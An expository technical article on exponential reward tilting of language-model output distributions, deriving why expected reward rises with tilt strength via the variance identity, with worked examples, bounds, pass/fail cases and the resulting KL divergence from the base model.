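# Reward-tilted sampling from a language model: why expected reward rises with tilt strength, and when that guarantee fails

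## What reward tilting does to a language model's distribution

Reward tilting changes how often a language model gives each possible response. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(βr), where r is the response's reward (a numerical score) and β is the tilt strength, then rescales the results to sum to one. High-reward responses become more common and low-reward ones rarer. Raising β strengthens this effect and never lowers the expected reward.

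Interest in reward tilting comes largely from work on alignment, the effort to make a language model's outputs match what people want. Much of that work trains a model to produce high-reward outputs while keeping it close to the original model, and the exact optimum of that trade-off is a tilted distribution. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) measure trained models and simpler sampling methods against this optimum.

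### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities along the way:

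$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If a response consists of two tokens and an end marker, with next-token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Real responses are much longer, so each one is much less probable. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The ratio of two responses' probabilities is therefore usually more informative than either probability alone.

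The base model is the language model before tilting, together with its sampling settings. It may already have been fine-tuned. The settings are included because they change p. Temperature sharpens or flattens each next-token distribution, and truncation removes the least likely tokens at each step. A response that contains a removed token has probability zero, and tilting cannot change that because zero times any exponential is zero.

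### Rewards, and averages over responses

A reward r(x, y) scores a complete response y to a prompt x. It usually comes from a reward model or from a verifier.

Developers train a reward model, typically a second neural network, on human comparisons between responses. They often use the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ for a prompt x to σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices likely. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) uses both the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to longer rankings.

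A verifier is a program that checks an answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the resulting reward as 1 if the verifier finds the response correct and 0 otherwise. A verifier gives the same response the same score every time, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists among its advantages over a learned reward model. *VeriGate* (2026) and others call this kind of reward an outcome reward, meaning one number for the whole text. Some systems score intermediate reasoning steps instead, but if the step scores are added up, the total is also one number for the complete response, so tilting applies unchanged.

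Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Response A has base probability 0.6 and reward 0, response B has 0.3 and reward 1, and response C has 0.1 and reward 2.

The *expectation* of the reward is its probability-weighted average over responses, here 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The *variance* is the average squared distance from that expectation, weighted the same way, here 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.45. The variance is zero only when every response that can occur earns the same reward.

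*Covariance* measures whether two quantities go up and down together. If responses A, B and C are 10, 20 and 50 words long, the expected length under the base model is 17. The covariance of length and reward is then the expected product of length minus 17 and reward minus 0.5, which is 7.5. It is positive because longer responses tend to earn more reward under the base model. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. All of these averages are over responses to one fixed prompt.

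### The tilted distribution

For a tilt strength β, the tilted distribution is

$$p_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

The denominator Z, called the normaliser, makes the new probabilities sum to one. It equals the average of exp(βr) under the base model, so it depends on β and the prompt but not on the response. At β = 0, every exponential equals 1, so Z = 1 and the new distribution is the same as the base model's.

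At β = 1 the example works out as follows.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.343 |

Dividing each product by their sum, Z = 2.154, gives the last column. Tilting raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1.064. Response A, which the base model gave more than half the time, is now the least likely of the three.

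B is the most likely response even though C has the highest reward, because the base model makes B three times as likely as C, and a tilt of strength 1 multiplies C's odds against B by only e ≈ 2.718. C overtakes B once β passes log 3, about 1.10. As β grows without bound, the distribution concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the base model can produce, here only C. A negative β would favour low rewards.

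A response gains probability exactly when exp(βr) exceeds Z. For positive β, this means its reward exceeds (log Z)/β. At β = 1 that threshold is 0.77, so B gains. The threshold rises towards the maximum reward as β increases, so B eventually loses the probability it gained. A particular good response can therefore become less likely as β rises, even though the expected reward never falls.

### What a tilt changes and what it leaves alone

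Dividing the tilted probability of one response by that of another cancels Z:

$$\frac{p_\beta(y\mid x)}{p_\beta(y'\mid x)}=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y'\mid x)}\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y)-r(x,y')\,]\big)$$

Tilting therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by the exponential of β times their reward difference. In the example, the base odds of C against A are 1 to 6. With β = 1, a reward difference of 2 multiplies them by e² ≈ 7.39, giving odds of about 1.23 to 1, which matches the tilted probabilities of 0.343 for C and 0.279 for A.

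For a Bradley–Terry reward model, this factor is also the predicted odds that a person prefers C to A, exp(2 − 0) or 7.39 to 1, which is a preference rate of about 88%. Tilting at β = 1 therefore multiplies the base model's odds of C over A by the predicted odds of human preference. This is not a reason to think β = 1 is the best setting.

Two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds at every tilt strength. If B were two responses with base probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and reward 1 each, the tilt would raise them to 0.252 and 0.126, which is still two to one. Tilting therefore doesn't correct the base model's faults among responses with equal rewards. With a verifier that gives correct answers a reward of 1 and all others 0, a tilt with β = 3 raises a base model's rate of correct answers from 10% to 69%, but a correct answer with muddled reasoning is still as likely relative to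 one with sound reasoning as it was before. As β grows, the tilted distribution approaches the base model's distribution restricted to responses that pass.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the tilted probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each product and Z by the same factor. With rewards −2, −1 and 0 in place of 0, 1 and 2, Z drops from 2.154 to 0.292, but the tilted probabilities stay at 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. The constant can differ between prompts, since each prompt has its own normaliser. This is convenient for learned rewards because, as Sargood and colleagues note, human rankings determine a reward only up to an added constant.

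Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. For example, rewards of 0, 10 and 20 at β = 0.1 give the same distribution as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1. A value of β therefore means little unless the spread of the rewards is known, and reusing it with another reward model requires checking how the two models' scales compare.

**Successive tilts.** Tilting by β₁ and then by β₂ gives the same distribution as tilting once by β₁ + β₂. Tilting the example by 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.439, 0.362 and 0.199, and tilting those by 0.5 again gives 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, the same as a single tilt by 1. A tilt of −β undoes a tilt of β. Exponents also add when the rewards differ, so tilting by a helpfulness score and then by a brevity score, in either order, is the same as tilting once by their weighted sum.

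### Why the normaliser is out of reach

With three responses, computing Z takes three multiplications and a sum. A real language model can produce any sequence of tokens up to some maximum length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of length 100, and computing Z exactly would require the probability and reward of every one. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino call the calculation infeasible for this reason in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), even though the set of responses is finite.

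Normalizing the base model's distribution doesn't require summing over all responses, because its next-token probabilities sum to one over the vocabulary at every step, which makes the probabilities of whole responses sum to one too. An outcome reward, however, is assigned only once the response is complete and can depend on all the tokens jointly, so the tilted distribution's sum over responses does not in general split into manageable sums over single tokens.

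The normaliser Z can be computed exactly when there are few possible responses. In an experiment on multiple-choice science questions, Wang and colleagues restricted a vision-language model to a single answer token from A to E, so the sum for Z has only five terms. For open-ended text, the odds formula still gives the exact odds between two responses under the tilted distribution from their base probabilities and rewards, because it doesn't require Z. Z can also be estimated from a sample of base-model responses, because it is an average under the base model.

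### Where exponential tilting comes from

Tilting is much older than language models. The Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher introduced it in 1932 to estimate the probability that a year's insurance claims add up to some unusually large amount. Gerber and Shiu (1994) explain the method in *Option Pricing by Esscher Transforms*. One multiplies the probability density of total claims by an exponential in the claim amount, choosing the strength so that the new mean equals the amount of interest. An approximation that is good near the mean can then be used far out in the original tail. Gerber and Shiu also observe that because an exponential is always positive, the transformed and original distributions assign probability zero to the same events, so a tilt cannot make an impossible event possible or the reverse.

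Harald Cramér used the same transformation to build a general theory of improbable values of sums of random variables. *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (Cramér, 1938) credits Esscher in a footnote and assumes that the normaliser is finite for a range of tilt strengths around zero. That assumption can fail for distributions with heavy tails. It holds for a language model with a maximum response length if every reward is finite, because the model has finitely many possible responses. Cramér's equations already contain the variance identity, which states that the mean of the tilted quantity grows with tilt strength at a rate equal to its variance.

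Another line of work derived the formula by looking for the distribution closest to a starting one among those that meet some requirement. The closest distribution is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, Csiszar (1975) built on theorems by Solomon Kullback and others to study the case where the requirement fixes the averages of certain quantities. If a distribution meets the requirement and equals the starting one times a constant times the exponential of a weighted sum of those quantities, it is the closest. When the reward is the only quantity, its weight is β. Of all distributions over A, B and C with an expected reward of 1.064, the tilt at β = 1 has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

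The most familiar interpretation of tilting in work on language models is Bayesian. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence and the aligned model as the posterior. The algebra matches exactly, because Bayes' rule also multiplies the prior by a factor and renormalises. The evidence is stipulated, though, since nobody has observed anything whose probability is proportional to exp(βr). Korbak and colleagues describe exponentiation as the standard way to turn a reward into a distribution, but they mention others, such as a hard filter that removes every response containing a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

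Their reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing the target distribution from producing samples from it. Either task can fail on its own. If the reward fails to capture what people want, even perfect sampling does not help. Even with a good reward, the sampler may not match the distribution that the reward defines.

### Two opposite meanings of β

The literature uses β in two reciprocal ways. Here a larger β means a stronger tilt, as it does for Sargood and colleagues, who also call it an inverse temperature. Korbak and colleagues instead write exp(r/β), where β is the size of the penalty for leaving the base model, so a larger β means a weaker tilt. Many papers call this penalty λ, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues and *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) do. Wang and colleagues use both forms, exp(r/λ) in the introduction and exp(βr) afterwards. The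 conversion is β = 1/λ.

Confusing the penalty with the tilt strength can change the result greatly. A penalty of 0.1 corresponds to a tilt strength of 10, which gives response C a probability above 0.999. Reading 0.1 as the tilt strength would give C a probability of 0.116, barely more than under the base model. The quickest way to check an unfamiliar formula is to let the parameter grow very large. If the distribution approaches the base model's, the parameter is a penalty, and its reciprocal is the tilt strength.

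## Why expected reward rises with tilt strength

As β rises, the expected reward under the tilted distribution changes at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under that distribution. A variance is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and the expected reward never falls as β rises. This identity holds whenever the base model has finitely many possible responses and the reward takes only finite values.

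For now, we fix one prompt x and omit it from the formulas. Let m(β) and V(β) be the expected value and variance of the reward under the tilted distribution p_β.

### The first two derivatives of log Z

The normaliser is a sum over responses:

$$Z(\beta)=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

With a maximum response length, this sum has finitely many terms, so its derivative is the sum of the terms' derivatives. Neither p(y) nor r(y) depends on β, and the derivative of exp(βr) with respect to β is r exp(βr). Therefore

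$$Z'(\beta)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Z is positive, because no term is negative and at least one is positive. Its logarithm therefore has a derivative, which is Z′/Z. Dividing each term of Z′ by Z turns p(y) exp(βr(y)) into the tilted probability:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log Z(\beta)=\sum_y r(y)\,p_\beta(y)=m(\beta)$$

The first derivative of the log-partition function is the expected reward. For the second derivative, differentiate Z′ in the same way, which brings down another factor of r, and apply the quotient rule:

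$$\frac{d^2}{d\beta^2}\log Z(\beta)=\frac{Z''}{Z}-\left(\frac{Z'}{Z}\right)^2=\mathbb{E}_\beta[r^2]-m(\beta)^2=V(\beta)$$

Here 𝔼_β is the average under the tilted distribution, and the last step uses the fact that variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average. Since m is the first derivative of log Z, m′ is the second derivative, so m′(β) = V(β).

A different route to the same identity shows where the extra reward comes from. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DreOPD*, a paper on image generators, start from the rate at which each output's own probability changes. For responses, that rate is

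$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,p_\beta(y)=p_\beta(y)\,\big[r(y)-m(\beta)\big]$$

As β increases, a response becomes more likely while its reward is above the current average m, and less likely once m exceeds its reward. In the example where A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, B becomes more likely until m reaches 1, at β ≈ 0.90, and less likely after that. If we multiply the rate of change of each response's probability by its reward r(y) and add the results, we get the average of r(r − m), which is again the variance V.

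Images form a continuous space, so Lin and colleagues use an integral instead of the sum. They assume a bounded reward, which lets them differentiate inside the integral. Their final formula has an extra factor because they divide the reward by a penalty before tilting.

### Log Z and the cumulants

Statisticians call log Z, as a function of β, the *cumulant generating function* of the reward. A generating function packs a sequence of numbers into the coefficients of a power series. Here the numbers are the reward's cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on:

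$$\log Z(\beta)=\kappa_1\beta+\frac{\kappa_2}{2!}\beta^2+\frac{\kappa_3}{3!}\beta^3+\cdots$$

Differentiating log Z n times with respect to β and setting β to zero gives the nth cumulant of the reward under the base model. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is the third central moment, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Cumulants from the fourth onwards are not central moments. In the example, the first three cumulants are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.3. At β = 1, the first three terms of the Taylor series for log Z sum to 0.5 + 0.45/2 + 0.3/6 = 0.775, while the true value is 0.768.

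The derivatives of log Z at any β give the cumulants of the reward under the distribution tilted by that β. Tilting that distribution further by s gives the normaliser Z(β + s)/Z(β). Its logarithm differs from log Z(β + s) only by log Z(β), which does not depend on s, so the two have the same derivatives in s.

If a reward is the sum of two scores that are independent under the base model, its normaliser is the product of the two scores' normalisers, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. Tilting therefore raises the expected reward by the sum of what each score would gain if it were the only reward.

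### The gain as an area

Integrating m′ = V from 0 to β gives the total gain:

$$m(\beta)-m(0)=\int_0^\beta V(t)\,dt$$

The gain in expected reward is the area under the curve of reward variance against tilt strength, from zero to β. The variance at zero tilt alone doesn't determine the gain, because the variance changes as tilt strength increases.

For a small tilt, the area is close to that of a rectangle with height V(0) and width β, so the gain is roughly βV(0). *BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models with reinforcement learning, points this out. In the example, the approximation gives an expected reward of 0.95 at β = 1, below the true 1.064. At β = 4 it gives 2.3, which is more than the reward of the best response, while the true value is 1.944.

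The table follows the example from β = 0 to β = 2.

| β | Expected reward m | Gain since the previous row | Variance V | Third central moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.26 | 0.580 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 1.064 | 0.30 | 0.617 | −0.055 |
| 1.5 | 1.356 | 0.29 | 0.533 | −0.259 |
| 2 | 1.587 | 0.23 | 0.387 | −0.298 |

The second half-unit of tilt raises expected reward more than the first because the variance of the reward grows at first. Response A has probability 0.6 under the base model, and moving probability away from it initially spreads the rewards out. The variance peaks at 0.620 near β = 0.90, where A and C are equally likely, and then shrinks as probability concentrates on C.

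The last column gives the rate at which the variance changes. To see why, differentiate V = Σ p_β(r − m)². The change in the probabilities contributes Σ p_β(r − m)³. The change in m contributes −2m′ Σ p_β(r − m), which is zero because deviations from a mean average out. So

$$V'(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[(r-m(\beta))^3\big]$$

The third central moment is positive when a few responses score far above the average and most score a little below it. A base model that only occasionally gives a good answer has rewards distributed this way, so its expected reward rises at an increasing rate at first. Once good answers are common and bad ones are rare, the moment becomes negative and the rise slows.

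### A proof without calculus

Writing the tilted average in terms of base-model averages gives the gain directly. Let 𝔼₀ be the average under the base model. Then m(β) = 𝔼₀[r exp(βr)]/Z, and Z = 𝔼₀[exp(βr)]. Subtracting m(0) = 𝔼₀[r] and using Z as a common denominator,

$$m(\beta)-m(0)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[r\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_0[r]\,\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\beta r}]}{Z(\beta)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(r,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z(\beta)}$$

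For β > 0, exp(βr) is larger for larger r, so r and exp(βr) rise together and their covariance should not be negative. To prove it, draw two responses independently from the base model and call their rewards r and r′. Multiplying out the brackets below confirms that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_0(r,\,e^{\beta r})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r-r')(e^{\beta r}-e^{\beta r'})\big]$$

Both brackets are positive when r > r′, negative when r < r′, and zero when r = r′. Their product is never negative, so neither is its average.

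In the example at β = 1, each pair of responses contributes the product of its two base probabilities, its reward difference and its difference in exp(r). A and B contribute 0.309, A and C contribute 0.767, and B and C contribute 0.140. The total is 1.216, and dividing by Z = 2.154 gives the gain of 0.564 shown in the table.

The argument above compares a tilted distribution only with the base model. The same argument covers two strengths β₁ < β₂ if the distribution tilted by β₁ replaces the base model as the starting point. The strengths of successive tilts add, so tilting that distribution by a further β₂ − β₁ gives the distribution for β₂, and the expected reward at β₂ is at least as high as at β₁.

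The proof applies to any non-negative weight that never decreases as the reward increases, not just the exponential. Any such weight raises the expected reward or leaves it unchanged, provided that the weights are not all zero. One example is a hard filter that discards every response below some score. The exponential stands out because it departs so little from the base model for the reward it gains, as the next section explains.

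For any threshold, the probability that a response's reward reaches it also never falls as β rises. The same argument works if any non-decreasing function of r replaces r in the covariance. One such function is 1 when the reward reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and its average is the probability of reaching the threshold. In the example, the probability of a reward of at least 1 rises from 0.400 at β = 0 to 0.722 at β = 1 and 0.928 at β = 2. The probability of a reward of 2 rises from 0.100 to 0.343 and then 0.660.

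### When the rise is strict

Expected reward rises as tilt strength increases, unless every response the base model can produce earns the same reward, in which case it stays constant.

The base model's *support* is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. No finite tilt changes the support, because every exponential is positive. If the reward is constant on the support, the variance V(β) is zero at every finite β and tilting has no effect. Otherwise, V(β) is positive at every finite β, and every increase in β raises the expected reward.

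How large the rise must be is a separate matter. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, prove a lower bound for rewards between 0 and R. Their own method adds a fixed adjustment to the score of each token in the vocabulary, and they use the exact tilt as the ideal against which to measure it. No reward can be further than R from the mean, so the average of (r − m)³ is at least −R times the average of (r − m)². This gives V′ ≥ −RV, which means that the variance can shrink no faster than e^(−Rβ). Integrating that worst case yields

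$$m(\beta)-m(0)\;\ge\;\frac{V(0)}{R}\left(1-e^{-R\beta}\right)$$

If the reward lies in an interval of width R, its variance is at most R²/4, so the gain in expected reward is at most βR²/4.

In the example, where R = 2 and V(0) = 0.45, these limits put the gain at β = 1 between 0.195 and 1. The true gain is 0.564. The lower bound is a useful guarantee because it requires only the base model's variance and the range of rewards, but it is a poor estimate of the gain. It also weakens as the range widens. Cohen and colleagues observe that subtracting a raw length penalty of up to 2,048 tokens from a correctness score of 0 or 1 would increase the range to 2,049. They recommend dividing the length by its maximum, which keeps the range at 2.

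### Negative, very strong and impossible tilts

The derivation also holds for negative β. The slope of m is still V(β), so making β more negative lowers the expected reward. In the example, the expected reward is 0.190 at β = −1 and approaches 0, the lowest possible reward, as β goes to minus infinity. In the covariance proof, a negative β makes exp(βr) fall as r rises, so the covariance changes sign.

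Negative tilts have some uses. Wang and colleagues allow β ≤ 0 when the reward model may be severely misaligned with what people want. Lin and colleagues use a negative tilt to represent a deliberately degraded image generator, and train a model to move away from it and past a better generator. The result is a stronger positive tilt if both generators are tilts of the same original by the same reward, but real generators may not be.

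As β grows without bound, m(β) approaches r_max, the highest reward in the base model's support. This is because multiplying every weight by exp(−βr_max) leaves the tilted probabilities unchanged, but keeps the weights of the best responses fixed as β grows while all others shrink to zero. The area under the variance curve from β = 0 onwards is therefore r_max − m(0), which is 1.5 in the example. Since this area is finite, large gains cannot continue indefinitely.

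How quickly expected reward approaches its maximum at large β depends on the gap between the best reward and the next best. In the example, B has the next-best reward, and its probability at large β is about 3e^(−β). The variance and the shortfall from the maximum of 2 are both close to that value, so they shrink exponentially. A reward that varies smoothly up to its maximum has no such gap. In a model with a continuous, bell-shaped input, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the variance at large tilts shrinks only like 1/β². When the reward falls away from its peak quadratically, the variance is about 1/(2β²) and the shortfall is about 1/(2β). Learned reward models give almost continuous scores over an enormous number of responses, so the slower rate is probably the better approximation at practical tilt strengths.

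Expected reward can also stay well below its limit, r_max, until β is very large. Suppose the base model gives one response a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and that its reward is 1 higher than that of every other response. Its reward is r_max, but β has to reach about 92 before this response is as likely as all the others combined.

**Unbounded rewards.** If responses can be arbitrarily long, Z can be infinite, in which case the tilted distribution does not exist. Suppose a response has length k with probability (1/2)^k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and its reward is its length. Each length then has weight (e^β/2)^k, and the weights have a finite sum only if β is below log 2, about 0.693. For β below log 2, the variance identity holds, and the expected reward rises from 2 at β = 0 to 5.7 at β = 0.5 and 11.2 at β = 0.6, growing without limit as β approaches log 2.

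A maximum length makes Z finite at every β, but the tilt can still give bad results. With such a limit in this example, a tilt of β = 1 puts about 95% of the probability on the ten longest lengths allowed. Expected reward still rises with β, as the identity requires, by shifting probability toward the longest allowed responses.

Z can be finite even when the reward is unbounded. If rewards followed a normal distribution with variance σ², tilting would shift the mean by βσ² and leave the variance unchanged, so expected reward would increase linearly with β, without limit. This cannot happen in a language model with finitely many responses, though a normal distribution may describe the middle range of its rewards well.

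Rewards of minus infinity are a different exception to the strictness result, which relies on every weight being positive. In their accuracy experiments, Cohen and colleagues give correct answers a reward of 0 and incorrect answers a reward of minus infinity. Incorrect answers then have zero weight at every positive β, so any tilt removes them all, and increasing β further has no effect.

### Pass/fail rewards

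A verifier that gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other has a particularly simple tilt. If the base model succeeds with probability q, correct responses have total weight qe^β and the rest have total weight 1 − q, so the tilted success rate is

$$q_\beta=\frac{q\,e^{\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{\beta}},\qquad \log\frac{q_\beta}{1-q_\beta}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\beta$$

The second equation shows that tilting adds β to the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. With β = 3, a success rate of 10% rises to 69% because the log-odds go from −2.20 to 0.80. If the two possible rewards are a and b instead of 0 and 1, the tilt adds β(b − a).

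| Base success rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 28.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 69.1% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The variance of a pass/fail reward is q_β(1 − q_β), which peaks at 1/4 when the success rate is one half. The success rates of all base models therefore follow the same S-shaped curve from different starting points. If the base success rate q is below 50%, the success rate rises faster and faster until it reaches 50%, at β = log((1 − q)/q), and more slowly after that. Reaching 50% takes β ≈ 2.2 from a base rate of 10%, and β ≈ 13.8 from one in a million. If q is already above 50%, each increase in β adds less than the one before. The exception is a model that never succeeds, whose success rate stays at zero for every β.

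In the pass/fail case, the lower bound by Cohen and colleagues is close to the true gain when success is common but far below it when success is rare. With a base success rate of 90%, the bound guarantees a gain of 8.6 percentage points at β = 3, and the true gain is 9.5. With a base rate of 10%, the guarantee is the same because q(1 − q) is the same, but the true gain is 59 points. The bound is loose here because it must also hold when the variance falls from the start, whereas the variance first rises when success is rare.

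### Many prompts at one tilt strength

A deployed system usually applies one β to many prompts. Each prompt has its own tilted distribution with its own normaliser, so each has its own expected reward m_x(β) and variance V_x(β). Averaging over prompts gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[m_x(\beta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[V_x(\beta)\big]$$

Averaged over prompts, expected reward never falls as tilt strength increases. Its rate of increase is the average variance of reward within each prompt, so differences between prompts don't contribute. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, and every response to the first earns 0 while every response to the second earns 10. The pooled rewards have a variance of 25, but tilting doesn't raise the expected reward, because all responses to the same prompt earn the same reward.

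A model's average accuracy likewise doesn't determine how much tilting will help. Suppose a base model solves 50% of attempts on a benchmark. If it has a 50% chance of solving each problem, a tilt of β = 1 raises its accuracy to 73%. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, no tilt changes its accuracy.

The tilted distribution should be normalised separately for each prompt, because users choose the prompts and the sampler can't change them. A single normaliser over all prompt–response pairs would let probability move between prompts, so part of the apparent gain in expected reward would come from giving easy prompts more weight.

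Zhou and colleagues calculated gains for two language models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 128 prompts from each of three benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics and APPS for programming. They reweighted 48 stored responses per prompt and averaged the gains over the prompts whose responses did not all earn the same reward. The fifth column below averages the gain at β = 1 over all 128 prompts, counting the excluded prompts as zero.

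| Model and benchmark | Prompts with varying rewards | Gain at β = 1 | Gain at β = 4 | Gain at β = 1 over all 128 prompts | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 22 | 0.104 | 0.266 | 0.018 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 55 | 0.118 | 0.298 | 0.051 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-8B, APPS | 63 | 0.096 | 0.342 | 0.047 | 0.485 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 107 | 0.142 | 0.348 | 0.119 | 0.383 |

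The largest possible gain and the gains at β = 1 and β = 4 are all averages over the prompts with varying rewards. On those prompts, the gains at β = 1 are fairly similar, between 0.096 and 0.142. Over all prompts, they range from 0.018 to 0.119, mostly because the share of prompts with varying rewards differs so much.

The small-tilt approximation βV(0) works well at β = 1 and badly at β = 4. For Qwen3-8B on MATH, it predicts a gain of 0.539 at β = 4, above the largest possible gain of 0.325. On APPS, it stays accurate up to larger values of β. At β = 1 it predicts a gain of 0.0965 and the actual gain is 0.0956, so the third central moment of the reward under the base model must have been close to zero on average.

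These figures describe reweighted batches and do not test a sampler. Zhou and colleagues found that the area under the variance curve matched the directly calculated gain to about one part in a million, but the identity guarantees this match for any set of scored responses. The batches may also miss some gains. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 62% chance that all 48 responses fail. Tilting then appears unable to help, although a strong enough tilt of the full distribution would.

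### Single samples, other qualities and approximate samplers

The guarantee is about average reward, so a single response from a strongly tilted distribution can still earn less reward than one from the base model. In the example, if one response is drawn from the base model and another independently from the tilt at β = 1, the tilted response earns more 54% of the time, the same 31% of the time and less 15% of the time. A stronger tilt can also make the reward less predictable. In the example, its standard deviation grows from 0.67 at β = 0 to 0.79 at β = 1.

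This guarantee applies only to the reward used for tilting. The expected value of any other quantity changes at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the reward, which can be negative. So if the reward is a reward model's score, human judgements of the same responses may get worse while the score improves.

The identity also assumes exact samples from p_β. Many practical methods only approximate them, and raising such a method's "strength" setting may not have the same effect as raising β. In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) study an image generator that develops several candidates in parallel, scores rough previews of them, and copies the promising ones. They show that if the previews and the scores from earlier rounds are held fixed, the weighted average of the preview rewards rises with β at a rate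 equal to their weighted variance.

That result applies the variance identity to the batch as if it were the base model, so the expected reward approaches the best reward in the batch as β grows. Gourabathina and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that the finished images come from the tilted distribution, because the previews are coarse, the candidates are few, the strength changes during generation, and the method returns only the best image at the end. For language models, raising the strength setting of some methods that steer generation one token at a time can lower the expected reward.

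## What the higher reward costs in departure from the base model

Tilting raises expected reward by moving the model away from the responses it would otherwise give. KL divergence measures how far it moves. No other distribution reaches the same expected reward with a smaller divergence from the base model, but each further gain of the same size requires a larger increase in divergence.

### KL divergence

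For two distributions q and p over the responses to one prompt, the KL divergence of q from p is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence of q from p is the average, over responses drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under q than under p. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Responses that q never produces contribute nothing. If q can produce a response that p cannot, the divergence is infinite. A tilt adds no new responses, so its divergence from the base model is finite.

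In the example with responses A, B and C, the logarithms of the ratios of tilted to base probability at β = 1 are −0.768, 0.232 and 1.232. Averaging them, weighted by the tilted probabilities 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, gives a divergence of 0.297 nats.

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. This follows from the inequality log u ≤ u − 1, which holds for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = p(y)/q(y) and averaging over q shows that −KL(q‖p) is at most the sum of p(y) − q(y) over the responses q can produce, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0.

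The order of the two distributions matters. KL(base‖tilted) is 0.268 in the example, not 0.297. Below, "divergence" without further detail means KL(tilted‖base).

The formula applies to whole responses. Cohen and colleagues note that the divergence between two language models over whole responses equals the expected sum of their next-token divergences, with the preceding tokens drawn from the first model. A divergence of 2 nats over a 200-token response averages 0.01 nats per token, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per response or per token.

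### What a tilt costs

Under a tilt, the logarithm of the probability ratio has a simple form, log(p_β(y)/p(y)) = βr(y) − log Z. Averaging over the tilted distribution gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,p)=\beta\,m(\beta)-\log Z(\beta)$$

where m(β) is the expected reward. At β = 1 this is 1.0645 − 0.7675 = 0.2970, as before. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same formula and identifies it as a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex curve and one of its tangents. The curve here is log Z plotted against tilt strength, which passes through zero at β = 0. Its tangent at β = 1 has slope 1.0645 and meets the vertical axis at −0.297, so the gap at zero is the KL divergence.

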